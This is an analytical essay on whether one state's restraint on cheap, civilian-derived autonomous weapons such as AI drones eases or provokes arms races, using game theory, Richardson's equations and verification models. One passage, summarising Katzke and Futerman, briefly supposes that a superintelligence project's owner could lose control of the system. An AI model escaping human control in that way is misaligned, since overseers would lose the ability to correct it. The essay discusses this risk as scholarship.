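# Unilateral restraint on cheap dual-use military AI and its effect on arms races

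## What it means for only some states to hold back

Unilateral restraint is a state's choice to forgo a weapon it could build, even though its rival has not made, or does not keep, a matching commitment. Suppose two neighbouring states dispute a border. The northern state has barred its army from fielding attack drones that pick their own targets, but the southern state has not. The southern army builds these drones from electric motors, cameras and image-recognition software, which it buys on the civilian market from suppliers who also serve farmers and film crews. The northern state could buy the same parts at any time. Its refusal might lead the southern state to build more drones, fewer, or as many as it had planned. The northern state might also abandon its refusal once the drones are ready across the border.

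Governments now face a version of this choice. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most states at talks in Geneva in November 2026 favoured a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but that states with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

### The terms

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition is close to the Pentagon's. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the US military separates such weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has chosen.

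The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is a fairly clear case. The lawyer Aurel Sari describes how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. The Harpy circles, searches for radar signals, compares each with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar goes silent, it breaks off. People compiled the library and decided how close a match has to be, but the weapon picks the specific radar. A newer example is the V2U, a Russian drone that appeared in February 2025 and can reportedly find and attack targets with no radio link to an operator.

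Other weapons are harder to classify. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones, but an operator must still approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. By Just Security's reading of the Pentagon's definition, the Altius is not fully autonomous, because a weapon qualifies only if its owner both can and does let it act alone. States also discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a forum that decides by consensus. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) wrote that international forums had no agreed definition, but in September the CCW's expert group settled on a working one. Its chair explained, in a United Nations transcript, that this definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its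 designers meant it for. The Altius probably counts as autonomous under this definition. A government could therefore truthfully call itself restrained under the Pentagon's definition while owning weapons that the CCW group's definition classes as autonomous.

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Examples include small drones, camera chips and image-recognition software. In June 2025 Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters, a type of drone that hobbyists also fly, carrying software that could correct their course after they lost the pilot's signal. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, liken AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and note that civilian engineers do most of the work on it. The northern state therefore still has the technology after it gives up the weapon. Its farmers still fly drones, its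 firms still improve the software, and it keeps most of what it would need to reverse its decision.

An arms race is a fast build-up in which each side arms in response to the other. The usual examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. If the southern state buys ten thousand drones and the northern state buys nothing, the southern state has armed, perhaps dangerously, but this is not an arms race. It is also not an arms race if both states replace old equipment on their normal schedule.

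In 1979 the scholar Michael Wallace set out how fast military spending grows in an arms race, as *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) recounts. Spending historically grew by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in a race it grew by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 to 25. To count as a race, the growth also had to come from the rivalry rather than from domestic politics. The article found no race in military AI by this standard. One estimate put American defence spending on AI-related research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Those figures are now old, and the standard is doubtful for cheap weapons, because a state might multiply its stock of small drones several times over and barely change its total military spending. Some scholars look at the growth of forces as well as budgets, and force growth is probably the better measure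 for small drones.

The last basic term is the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another feel less safe, so that it arms too. This can happen even if neither side wants a war. In the First World War, fear of French work on poison gas helped drive Germany towards chemical weapons, which caused more suffering on both sides without much military gain for either. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, raised the dilemma for autonomous weapons when he asked how a country that still uses machines only to assist people responds if its competitors let machines decide, and those machines decide faster, even if badly.

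Restraint by one state can offer a way out of an arms race only if its rival is arming out of fear. In that case, the northern state can avoid frightening the southern one by not building a drone. But if the southern state wants the disputed land, it may see that restraint as a chance to take it. The political scientist Charles Glaser has argued that arming is sometimes the rational policy, even when the rival will arm in reply, and that in other situations restraint or arms control serves a state better.

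### How restraint becomes one-sided

If one of two rivals bound by a treaty cheats, the restrained state (the one that forgoes the weapon) believes, possibly for years, that the restraint is mutual, and it can react only once it finds out. Cheating can be hard to distinguish from exploiting a loophole. Before the First World War, a treaty banned only poison gas released from projectiles. Germany released its chlorine at Ypres from canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre point out the treaty technically allowed.

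Some governments plan for cheating. Before they ratified the 1925 Geneva protocol against gas, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop being binding if any country failed to comply. Under those terms, the legal obligation to hold back lasts only until someone discovers a violation.

A rival may also openly refuse to join, in which case the restrained state knows when it signs that its rival is not bound. At a September 2026 meeting to prepare for the Seventh Review Conference of the United Nations' Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions on weapons that use AI, while Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Because the CCW works by consensus, Russia can block such a protocol there, and the states that want one would then have to negotiate it elsewhere, without Russia.

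A state can also limit itself through its own policy, without a treaty. The closest American example is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It is an imperfect example because it requires that operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. Just Security reads it as authorising no offensive, fully autonomous weapons at present, but adds that the Pentagon has never said outright that it deploys none. A government can also lift its own policy without anyone else's agreement, so a rival deciding whether to hold back in return has to guess how long the policy will last. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

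These differences limit what one historical case can tell us about another. A government that signed a ban and hid its programme was not reacting to a neighbour's freely chosen policy, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how the southern state would respond to the northern one.

### What a state gives up

States can hold back at different stages in the life of a weapon. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applies early and is meant to keep states away from the technology behind the bomb. The bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions forbid states to make or stockpile the weapons but do not restrict the technology. The 1907 Hague Convention limited use, so states could own aircraft but could not bomb "undefended" cities from them. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement, limits exports of certain missiles.

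A state may accept one of these limits and refuse another. The northern state could forbid its army to use autonomous drones in war but still pay a laboratory to perfect them. A suspicious neighbour would then give less weight to its promise. The northern state could also refuse to own such drones but let its companies sell the targeting software abroad, where it may be arming another state's rival.

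The line between possession and use is especially thin for drones, because the difference may lie in the software. An army that owns the Altius but requires an operator to approve each attack has limited its use of the drone without giving it up. It could drop that rule far faster than it could build a new weapon.

Restraint can also depend on the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and limiting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. A state that followed this proposal would give up autonomous drones that target soldiers but could keep those that target radars.

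### Four possible outcomes

Suppose the northern state holds back, and the southern state either makes no promise to do the same or breaks its promise. The southern state might then build more drones than it would have built against an equally armed neighbour, because each one gives it a larger advantage. If the northern state sticks to its policy, no race follows, but it may have to give way over the border. That could be worse for the northern state than a race, so the absence of a race does not show that restraint was harmless.

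The restrained state may instead drop its restraint, and a race follows. Something like this has happened in wartime. James Morrow, whose work Lamberth and Scharre cite, studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, though domestic institutions made democracies somewhat more likely to keep complying. Morrow concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare." But the study covers conduct in war, where the provocation is immediate. A government watching a build-up in peacetime has more time and more options. It might buy jammers and anti-drone guns instead of drones. If the southern state responds with still more drones, the two are in an arms race even though the northern state never acquired the weapon it had renounced.

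The rival may also hold back. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both showed restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without a formal agreement. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this restraint mostly to each side's fear that the other would reply in kind. That explanation does not fit unilateral restraint well, because a state that has given up a weapon cannot threaten to reply in kind unless it can rebuild quickly.

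Restraint of this sort can also end by accident, so a study that stops too early can record it as a success. Britain and Germany both had bombers when the Second World War began, but at first they spared each other's cities. That restraint still held in July 1940. In August, German aircraft strayed off course and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz.

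Finally, the rival may do what it would have done anyway. The southern state may be arming against a third country, or to keep its factories busy. The think tank CNAS (2021) judged that militaries' pursuit of AI looked more like the routine adoption of new technology than a race, and routine adoption would go ahead whatever the neighbours did. A rival that abstains may also appear to be cooperating when it simply did not want the weapon. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable.

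This makes the outcomes hard to tell apart from the outside. A southern state that exploits its neighbour's restraint and one that ignores it both arm while the northern state does not. They differ in how many drones the southern state would have built if the northern state had armed too, which no archive records. Historians can look for plans that predate the restraint, or for the reasons leaders gave in private. Modellers and experimenters can vary the restraint and hold everything else fixed, but they have to work with invented states or survey respondents.

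### Why a low price might matter

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often argue that because the weapons are cheap, states will race to acquire them. In a 2015 open letter, a group of AI and robotics researchers warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with developing them, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, reports a fear that countries with lower safety standards could quickly pull ahead.

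The entry cost of a weapon is what a state must spend to get a first usable one. If it is low, more states can acquire the weapon, and the northern state may face four armed neighbours rather than the one it would face if the weapon were expensive. An agreement then needs more signatories to be worth anything. A cheap programme is also easier to hide, because it needs no conspicuous budget and its parts can arrive in the same crates as farm equipment.

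But a low price may also make restraint safer. If the northern state can quickly buy the same motors and cameras, it can wait and see, and the southern state gains only a short lead by rushing.

Which of these effects is stronger depends partly on how cheap the weapons are, and a weapon with cheap components is not necessarily cheap. Image-recognition software has become easier to produce. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance on ImageNet, a standard test, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, a roughly 4,000-fold fall. But an army still has to pay for airframes, warheads, testing, training and replacements for the drones it loses, and it has to pay again for the next model if its rival keeps improving. Its matching cost, what it must spend to keep level with the leading state, could be high even where the entry cost is low. Only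 procurement records and production figures can show whether this is true of autonomous drones, which count as cheap only by comparison with what states have paid for other weapons.

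## Three models of how a rival responds to restraint

The southern state might exploit its neighbour's restraint, be reassured by it, or take little notice. Writers on AI and war hold versions of all three views, and each view rests on a simple model. The models show what else someone has to believe to hold each view. They cannot show which view is right, because whoever builds a model chooses its numbers. All the scores and coefficients below are illustrative.

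### Restraint as an opportunity

People who expect rivals to exploit restraint usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse when both act selfishly than when neither does. Suppose each state can either arm or hold back. Each cell below gives the northern state's score, then the southern state's, and higher is better.

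| | South holds back | South arms |
|---|---|---|
| **North holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **North arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the northern state holds back, the southern state scores 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If the northern state arms, the southern state scores 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. The southern state therefore arms in either case. The northern state reasons the same way, so both arm and score 2 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had held back.

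In this game, the southern state would arm whether or not the northern state showed restraint, so restraint does not cause it to arm. Restraint only raises the southern state's payoff from 2 to 4 and lowers the northern state's from 2 to 1, which gives the northern state a reason to drop its restraint as soon as it finds itself alone. A rival would build more because its neighbour is unarmed only if the prize for being the only armed state were larger. If that prize were 6, arming would gain the southern state 3 points against a restrained neighbour but only 1 against an armed one, and it might fund a much bigger programme.

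Rivals usually face this choice more than once, which can make mutual restraint sustainable. Suppose the two states play the game every year, each threatens to arm permanently if the other ever arms, and each values next year's score at a fraction d of this year's. If both keep the bargain, each gets 3 every year. A state that breaks it gets 4 that year and 2 every year after. Keeping the bargain is at least as good when 3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + 2d/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ 1/2. So two states that value next year's score at least half as much as this year's can both hold back, even though each would score higher this year by arming.

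The bargain fails if cheating stays hidden long enough. If the northern state needs n years to discover a violation, the southern state collects 4 in each of those years, and the condition becomes dⁿ ≥ 1/2. With a three-year delay, d has to be at least about 0.79. If the northern state never finds out, no amount of patience is enough. The bargain also fails if the northern state promises to hold back whatever happens, because the southern state can then collect 4 every year without retaliation.

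Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that AI weapons are close to impossible to discover. He calls plans such as a ban on lethal AI drones, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, "unwise and unlikely to succeed". They need universal compliance, he writes, but a government can hide or falsify software and training data fairly easily. Inspections would not solve this, because every major power is trying to break into its rivals' AI systems, and inspectors would have a chance to spy. The ingredients of the weapons, including drone designs, explosives, chips and freely downloadable AI models, are also already widespread and easy to conceal.

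Ferguson also explains why a country that restrained itself alone would do badly. People react too slowly to stop an attack by 10,000 AI-enabled drones, so only a defender with its own AI could counter one. He reports that drones now cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. He argues that the United States lost its 2026 war with Iran, which it should have won, partly because it lacked large AI-enabled drone and anti-drone forces.

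This is good evidence that an army without drones suffers, but much weaker evidence about autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on such weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that the drones at the front in Ukraine were still mostly remotely controlled. A state that gave up only autonomous weapons could keep remotely controlled drones. The United States had not chosen to forgo the drones it lacked in Iran, and Ferguson blames the shortage on slow procurement and an attachment to expensive crewed ships and aircraft. So neither war shows a rival taking advantage of a limit that its opponent had set for itself.

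The demand for universal compliance is also stronger than the prisoner's dilemma requires. The northern state needs to know what its neighbour is doing, but it can live with a cheat on another continent. Ferguson himself expects many middling powers to acquire significant drone forces, but thinks that superpower status will take investments comparable to those the United States and the Soviet Union made in nuclear weapons. A programme of that size should be harder to hide than a few workshops. Ferguson discloses that he is a limited partner in six AI venture funds and holds shares in Nvidia, among other companies, so he has a financial interest in continued AI development. His argument still depends on how well outsiders can verify compliance rather than on the game itself.

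### Restraint as reassurance

The opposite view replaces the prisoner's dilemma with an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to chase a hare. Mutual restraint now scores 4 and being the only armed state scores 3, while the other scores stay the same.

| | South holds back | South arms |
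|---|---|---|
| **North holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **North arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The southern state now does best by matching its neighbour. If the northern state holds back, the southern state gets 4 by holding back too and 3 by arming. If the northern state arms, the southern state gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. Two peaceable states can therefore be stuck in mutual arming, the worse outcome, because each expects the other to arm.

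Each state's choice depends on how confident it is that the other will hold back. If p is the southern state's estimate of the chance that its neighbour will hold back, holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is at least as good when p is 1/2 or more. A visible, lasting act of restraint by the northern state could raise p above 1/2, so one-sided restraint can end a race in this model, although it achieves nothing in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

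But the northern state does not know which game its neighbour is playing. Suppose it has peaceable scores itself and must move first. If it arms, the southern state will arm too, whatever its motives, and the northern state gets 2. If it openly holds back, it gets 4 from a peaceable neighbour and 1 from a greedy one. Holding back therefore gives it a higher expected score if the chance that the neighbour is peaceable is above one in three.

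If the northern state can buy cheap drones later, it spends less time in the worst position. Suppose this raises its average score against a greedy neighbour from 1 to 1.8. Holding back is then worth trying if there is more than a one in eleven chance that the neighbour is peaceable. But the southern state also knows that the northern state could reverse its restraint within months, which makes a promise of restraint harder to believe, so the promise may not raise p to 1/2.

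Some of the most developed recent arguments for restraint concern very advanced AI rather than cheap weapons. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) discuss a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They start from what supporters of a race believe, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If so, a rival who saw the project nearing completion might attack the data centres. If the project succeeded anyway, its owner might lose control of a system more powerful than any army. Even if the owner kept control, the handful of people in charge could use the system to overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that winning alone is worse than mutual restraint, which makes the race an assurance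 game, or what they call a trust dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the two governments would not need perfect verification, because so much is at stake. For example, if mutual restraint scored 10 instead of 4 above and the other scores stayed the same, a state would hold back once it saw a one in eight chance that the other would too.

Little of this applies to a small drone that picks its own targets. Owning the only such drones would not invite a nuclear strike or put the northern state's constitution at risk, and Katzke and Futerman do not claim that it would. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. They suggest that governments deal with autonomous military drones in separate agreements.

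There is some reason to think that cheap autonomous weapons could still produce an assurance game. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* warns that automated forces could speed up combat until people no longer control it. It compares this to the "flash crashes" that automated trading has helped to cause in financial markets, where regulators can at least halt trading. But this danger arises mainly when both sides have automated forces. It lowers the score for an arms race but has little effect on the score for being the only armed state, so the temptation to arm alone remains. The risk of fielding badly tested weapons is more relevant, since drones can malfunction even if only one state has them. However, mutual restraint saves less money when the weapon is cheap, so the assurance game fits small drones less naturally than aircraft carriers.

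Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also consider very advanced AI, but they mean something different by restraint. In their proposal, the United States might still develop the technology but would promise never to use it to threaten another country's survival, so that China or Russia would have less reason to start a preventive war. Most of the paper is about why such a promise is hard to believe. A government can make a sacrifice to show that it means well, but an aggressive government would willingly make the same sacrifice, because it has even more to gain from keeping its rivals from acting until it is strong enough to ignore them. Even a sincere government can change its mind once it has overwhelming power, or lose an election to a party that does not keep the promise.

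Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is very difficult if everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain such power, but more feasible if its rivals are unsure. A rival may need only enough reassurance to put off a war. Parts of this apply to the border dispute. A northern state that planned to seize the land could announce a ban on autonomous drones, wait for its neighbour to relax, and then buy thousands. But it would gain far less than the owner of a superintelligent system, so a moderate penalty for breaking its word might deter it.

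In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" in a third sense, to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economy. They argue that falling behind China in AI matters only if the gap is large enough to undermine the security of the United States, which has a favourable position and a nuclear deterrent. They would like the US military to replace personnel with drones at an increasing rate, so their restraint does not mean giving up weapons.

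Still, their point about security matters for the models, because a state with other means of defence might do better than the 1 that both tables give the lone restrainer, the worst score. If a peaceable northern state could score 2.5 while its neighbour armed, it would prefer restraint whatever the neighbour did, and it would not need reassurance. The United States might be in that position with small drones, though a state with a disputed land border and no nuclear weapons probably is not.

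### A rival with its own reasons

Both games assume that the southern state pays close attention to what its neighbour does. Scharre's account of military AI adoption suggests that militaries often focus on their own affairs instead. In the same 2025 interview, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he describes the United States and China as being in an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race. He estimates that Chinese AI companies are six to twelve months behind American ones, but that the US military is five or perhaps ten years behind the best technology available. With delays that long, a year's lead in the laboratory matters little compared with how quickly each military can change its procurement and habits.

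His best example compares the US Air Force with the US Army. Being a pilot is central to people's identity in the Air Force, and those who fly Reaper drones from the ground wear flight suits. The Army has no such attachment. It lets enlisted soldiers operate its drones and adopted automated take-off and landing earlier. The two services used basically the same technology from the same company and faced the same foreign rivals, so the difference cannot be due to them.

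This shows that internal habits affect how fast a military automates, but it does not rule out an effect from rivals, and Scharre thinks there is one. He shares Robert Work's worry that an opponent's faster machines will push an army to automate too. Rodriguez, summarising the interview, writes that Scharre considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic because of these military incentives. Scharre argued in his 2021 article that the United States should try to shape the competition rather than stay out of it.

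The political scientist Dieter Senghaas held a stronger version of this view. Ron Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, quotes him as calling the idea that states arm in reaction to each other "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". Senghaas thought research on the history of particular weapons showed that domestic considerations drive armaments policy. If he was right, the southern state will build its drones on schedule regardless of how many its neighbour buys.

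In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a Lawfare article mostly about the most advanced AI, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) give a different argument against the idea of a race. They point out that military AI has no finish line and that a lead does not last, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI's release of o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. A country that advances quickly may therefore help its rival advance faster too.

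If that is true of weapons, restraint could slow a rival without calming it, by giving it less to copy. The effect is probably weak for cheap drones, because the southern state could go on learning from civilian companies and other people's wars even if its neighbour stopped work. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft, where the advantage lay in factories and manufacturing skill. The ability to make millions of drones is likewise harder to copy than drone software, which may leak quickly.

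Arbel and Tokson still think that rivals react to each other. They argue that talk of a race can create one, because each country treats the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent. Their view is close to the assurance game. These writers disagree less about whether states react than about how much of their arming is a reaction, which an equation can express.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and began writing equations for the causes of war while he was there. His model of an arms race is still the standard one. Let x be the northern state's stock of arms and y the southern state's:

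dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides, dx/dt and dy/dt, are the rates at which the two stocks change over time, t. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly the northern and southern states, respectively, react to each other's arms. The coefficients a and b represent the cost and weariness of keeping up arms in the north and south, which slow each side down more as its stock grows. The grievances, g and h, are the amounts by which the north and south would arm even if neither had any weapons, and they can be negative if a state is content. In this model, l is the southern state's fear of its neighbour, and h covers its other reasons for arming.

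With a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 1, the two states are identical, so their stocks are equal when they stop changing. Setting the right-hand sides to zero with x = y gives 0.5x − x + 1 = 0, so both stocks settle at 2. If the northern state instead keeps its stock at 0, the southern state's equation becomes dy/dt = −y + 1, and its stock settles at 1. The northern state's restraint halves the southern state's arsenal, but the southern state still builds some weapons because its grievance remains.

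Cheaper arming lowers a and b, in this example to 0.4. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* give the general rule that the two stocks settle only if ab is greater than kl. Here ab is 0.16 and kl is 0.25, so the stocks grow without limit. If both states start with nothing, each has about 17 units after ten periods and about 64 after twenty. If its neighbour stays at 0, the southern state settles at h/b = 1/0.4 = 2.5.

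| Cost and weariness (a = b) | Level each side reaches if both arm | Southern level if the north stays at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3.3 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | no limit | 2.5 |

As the price falls, the northern state's restraint prevents more arming (middle column) but also leaves it further behind its rival (last column). Someone who cares mostly about the race will conclude that restraint matters most for cheap weapons, while a general who has to defend the border will focus on the gap between the two states.

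The table depends on treating a and b as prices, but Smith points out that they could also represent bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a state moves towards a target. The table also depends on each state reacting to the other's whole arsenal. Richardson considered a version in which states react to the difference between the two arsenals instead. If K and L, the strength of that reaction, are 0.5 and a and b are 0.4, both sides settle at 2.5, and a southern state facing an unarmed neighbour settles at about 1.1. This version never produces a runaway race, however cheap arms become. Richardson thought it inadequate by itself for that reason, because arms races do occur.

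The evidence for the equations is thin. Richardson tested them on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from a combined £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. His line fitted the growth very closely, but he had only four data points. As Smith explains, the same growth could have come from pressures inside each country, or from both sides responding to a third party. Later researchers found limited evidence of stable reactions between rivals. India and Pakistan appeared to react to each other in a stable way from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seemed to break down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

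Delays make the data even harder to interpret. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a reaction time to a more elaborate version of the equations. When the delay passes certain critical values, a stable balance can turn into a repeating cycle of build-up, exhaustion, détente and new fear. If the northern state announced its restraint just as such a cycle was turning down, it might credit the restraint for a decline that would have happened anyway.

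### What the equations leave out

Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In his model, a state always has less reason to arm when its neighbour is unarmed, so the model leaves out states that would see an unarmed neighbour as an opportunity.

One can add temptation to the model by hand, by supposing that the southern state arms at an extra rate m whenever its neighbour has nothing. With a and b back at 1, the southern state then settles at 1 + m instead of 1. It settled at 2 when both states were armed, so restraint increases its arsenal if m is greater than 1. The threshold is 1 because that is how much fear contributed in the two-sided race, where lx was 0.5 × 2. Restraint removes the fear and adds the temptation, so the rival arms more only if the temptation is larger. Ferguson and the advocates of reassurance disagree about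 which is larger, and nobody has measured either quantity for autonomous drones.

The equations also don't explain how the northern state stays at 0, since its own equation implies that it should be arming. When the southern state has 1 unit, the northern state is under pressure to add 0.5 × 1 + 1, or 1.5 units per period, and when the southern state has 2.5 units, the pressure is 2.25. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* concludes that, in general, one-sided disarmament does not last in this model unless the other side has no arms and the disarmed side has no grievance. Something outside the model, such as a treaty or a strong public aversion to the weapon, has to keep overriding the pressure.

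Suppose the northern state holds back only until it is 2 units behind. If a and b are both 1, the gap never exceeds 1 and restraint lasts. If they are both 0.4 and the southern state starts from nothing, the gap passes 2 after about four periods and the northern state starts to arm. Because ab is still below kl, the two then enter a race with no ceiling, which restraint has delayed by about four periods. A northern state that could tolerate a gap of 3 would never have given up, since its neighbour would have stopped at 2.5. A low price may help the northern state tolerate a larger gap, but it also has to survive whatever its neighbour does before it catches up.

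A rival that arms while its neighbour holds back may still be acting out of fear, since in the worked example a frightened southern state with a grievance still builds something. Its motive can be inferred from how its rate of building changes when the northern state's arsenal changes for a reason unrelated to the south, such as a court ruling or a budget crisis. If the southern state sees the northern state cancel its drones and slows down, it was arming out of fear. If it speeds up, it was waiting for an opportunity. If it keeps building at the rate it had already planned, it was arming for reasons of its own.

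## Why compliance is hard to check when the technology is cheap and civilian

The northern state can't work out why its neighbour is arming without knowing how fast it is arming. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a state can always supply this information by letting inspectors in. They see the main obstacle to arms control as what else the inspectors would see.

### When a rival is tempted to cheat

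Coe and Vaynman model one state that might arm and another that watches it. In the border dispute, these are the southern and northern states respectively. In each period, the northern state either offers a settlement or takes a costly step, such as an attack, sanctions or a build-up of its own. If the southern state accepts the offer, it then decides whether to invest in drones. The investment may fail, in which case the southern state has to try again. If it succeeds, the southern state has a strong incentive to reveal the drones and demand better terms.

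Without a deal, the southern state keeps investing, and the northern state either puts up with this or reacts. Both outcomes waste money. The two could do better with a deal in which the southern state stays unarmed and, in return, gets better terms on the border. Suppose that there are no inspections and the northern state relies on its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages. The deal can then hold only if

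d[L + t(1 − L)]S ≥ −k + dL[W − V]

The right-hand side is the southern state's temptation to cheat. W is what it can expect once it has the weapon, and V is what it can expect if the deal collapses before then, so W − V is the weapon's advantage. L is the chance that one period's investment produces the weapon, and k is the cost of that investment. As in the repeated game above, d is the value of next period's score as a fraction of this period's.

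The left-hand side is what the southern state stands to lose by cheating. S is the total that the two states gain by keeping the deal instead of letting it collapse, so it is also the most the northern state could offer as a reward for compliance. The southern state loses that reward if its investment succeeds and the drones appear, which has probability L. It also loses the reward if the investment fails but the northern state detects it. The chance of detection in any one period is t, so this second outcome has probability t(1 − L).

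Suppose d is 0.95, L is 0.2, S is 3 and W − V is 10. If arming costs 1 per period, the right-hand side is 0.9, and a detection chance of about 15 percent per period is enough to deter cheating. If arming costs 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.8, and the northern state needs a detection chance of about 54 percent. The table adds two variations. Like the scores in the earlier games, these numbers are only illustrative.

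| Cost of arming (k) | Chance of success per period (L) | Advantage from the weapon (W − V) | Detection chance needed (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 10 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 12% |

A lower price makes cheating harder to deter, but only up to a point. Even if arming were free, the northern state would need a detection chance of about 58 percent, not much more than when arming costs 0.1. Speed can matter more than price. If the chance of success per period rises from 20 to 30 percent, as in the third row, the northern state has to catch its neighbour almost every time. Small drones built from civilian parts are likely to be both cheap and quick to make.

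In the last row, W − V is halved, which lowers the required detection chance to about 12 percent. W − V is smaller if the northern state can catch up quickly, as it might with cheap drones. A low price therefore has two opposite effects on how closely a restrained state has to watch its rival. The effect of faster catch-up could be the larger one if the restrained state has kept its engineers and suppliers ready.

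The table keeps S at 3 throughout, which makes sense if the collapse of the deal would bring a war or an arms race, because S is then whatever that conflict would destroy. Even so, a race in cheap drones might destroy less than a race in battleships. If the northern state would simply put up with its neighbour's arming, the deal saves only the cost of the arming itself. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman put this cost at k/(1 − d(1 − L)), which is about 4.2 when k is 1 but only 0.42 when k is 0.1. That leaves very little with which to reward compliance. (W − V would also be different in this case, so one cannot simply put 0.42 into the condition above.)

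Civilian technology makes detection harder in two ways. It lowers t, because a secret programme can pass for an ordinary business. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons for this reason. Civilian technology also causes false alarms. A drone factory that doubles in size might be secretly arming the southern state, or it might be selling more crop sprayers. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that the northern state may miss cheating but never wrongly detects it. They write that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, but that a high rate makes a deal harder to sustain, since a state may be punished even if it complies.

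### What inspectors learn

Inspections raise t. If they did nothing else, the two states could always make a deal, because the southern state would lose nothing by admitting inspectors. But inspectors who look for drones in an army base also see the rest of the base. They may learn where the air defences are, how many vehicles work and which officers are unhappy. Inspections that prove compliance can therefore also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency-security trade-off.

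Inspections must therefore be thorough enough to deter the southern state from cheating, but they must not reveal so much that the northern state would rather use what it has learned to attack or out-arm its neighbour than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but to be sure of this, inspectors had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and question the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the programmes. Hussein lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams.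 Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at these sites, and senior American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman think that Iraq would otherwise have accepted the inspections, and that the 2003 war would not have happened. The first claim is well supported, partly by captured recordings of Hussein's meetings. The second is less certain, because the US government was already trying to overthrow Hussein and might have kept trying after it had its proof.

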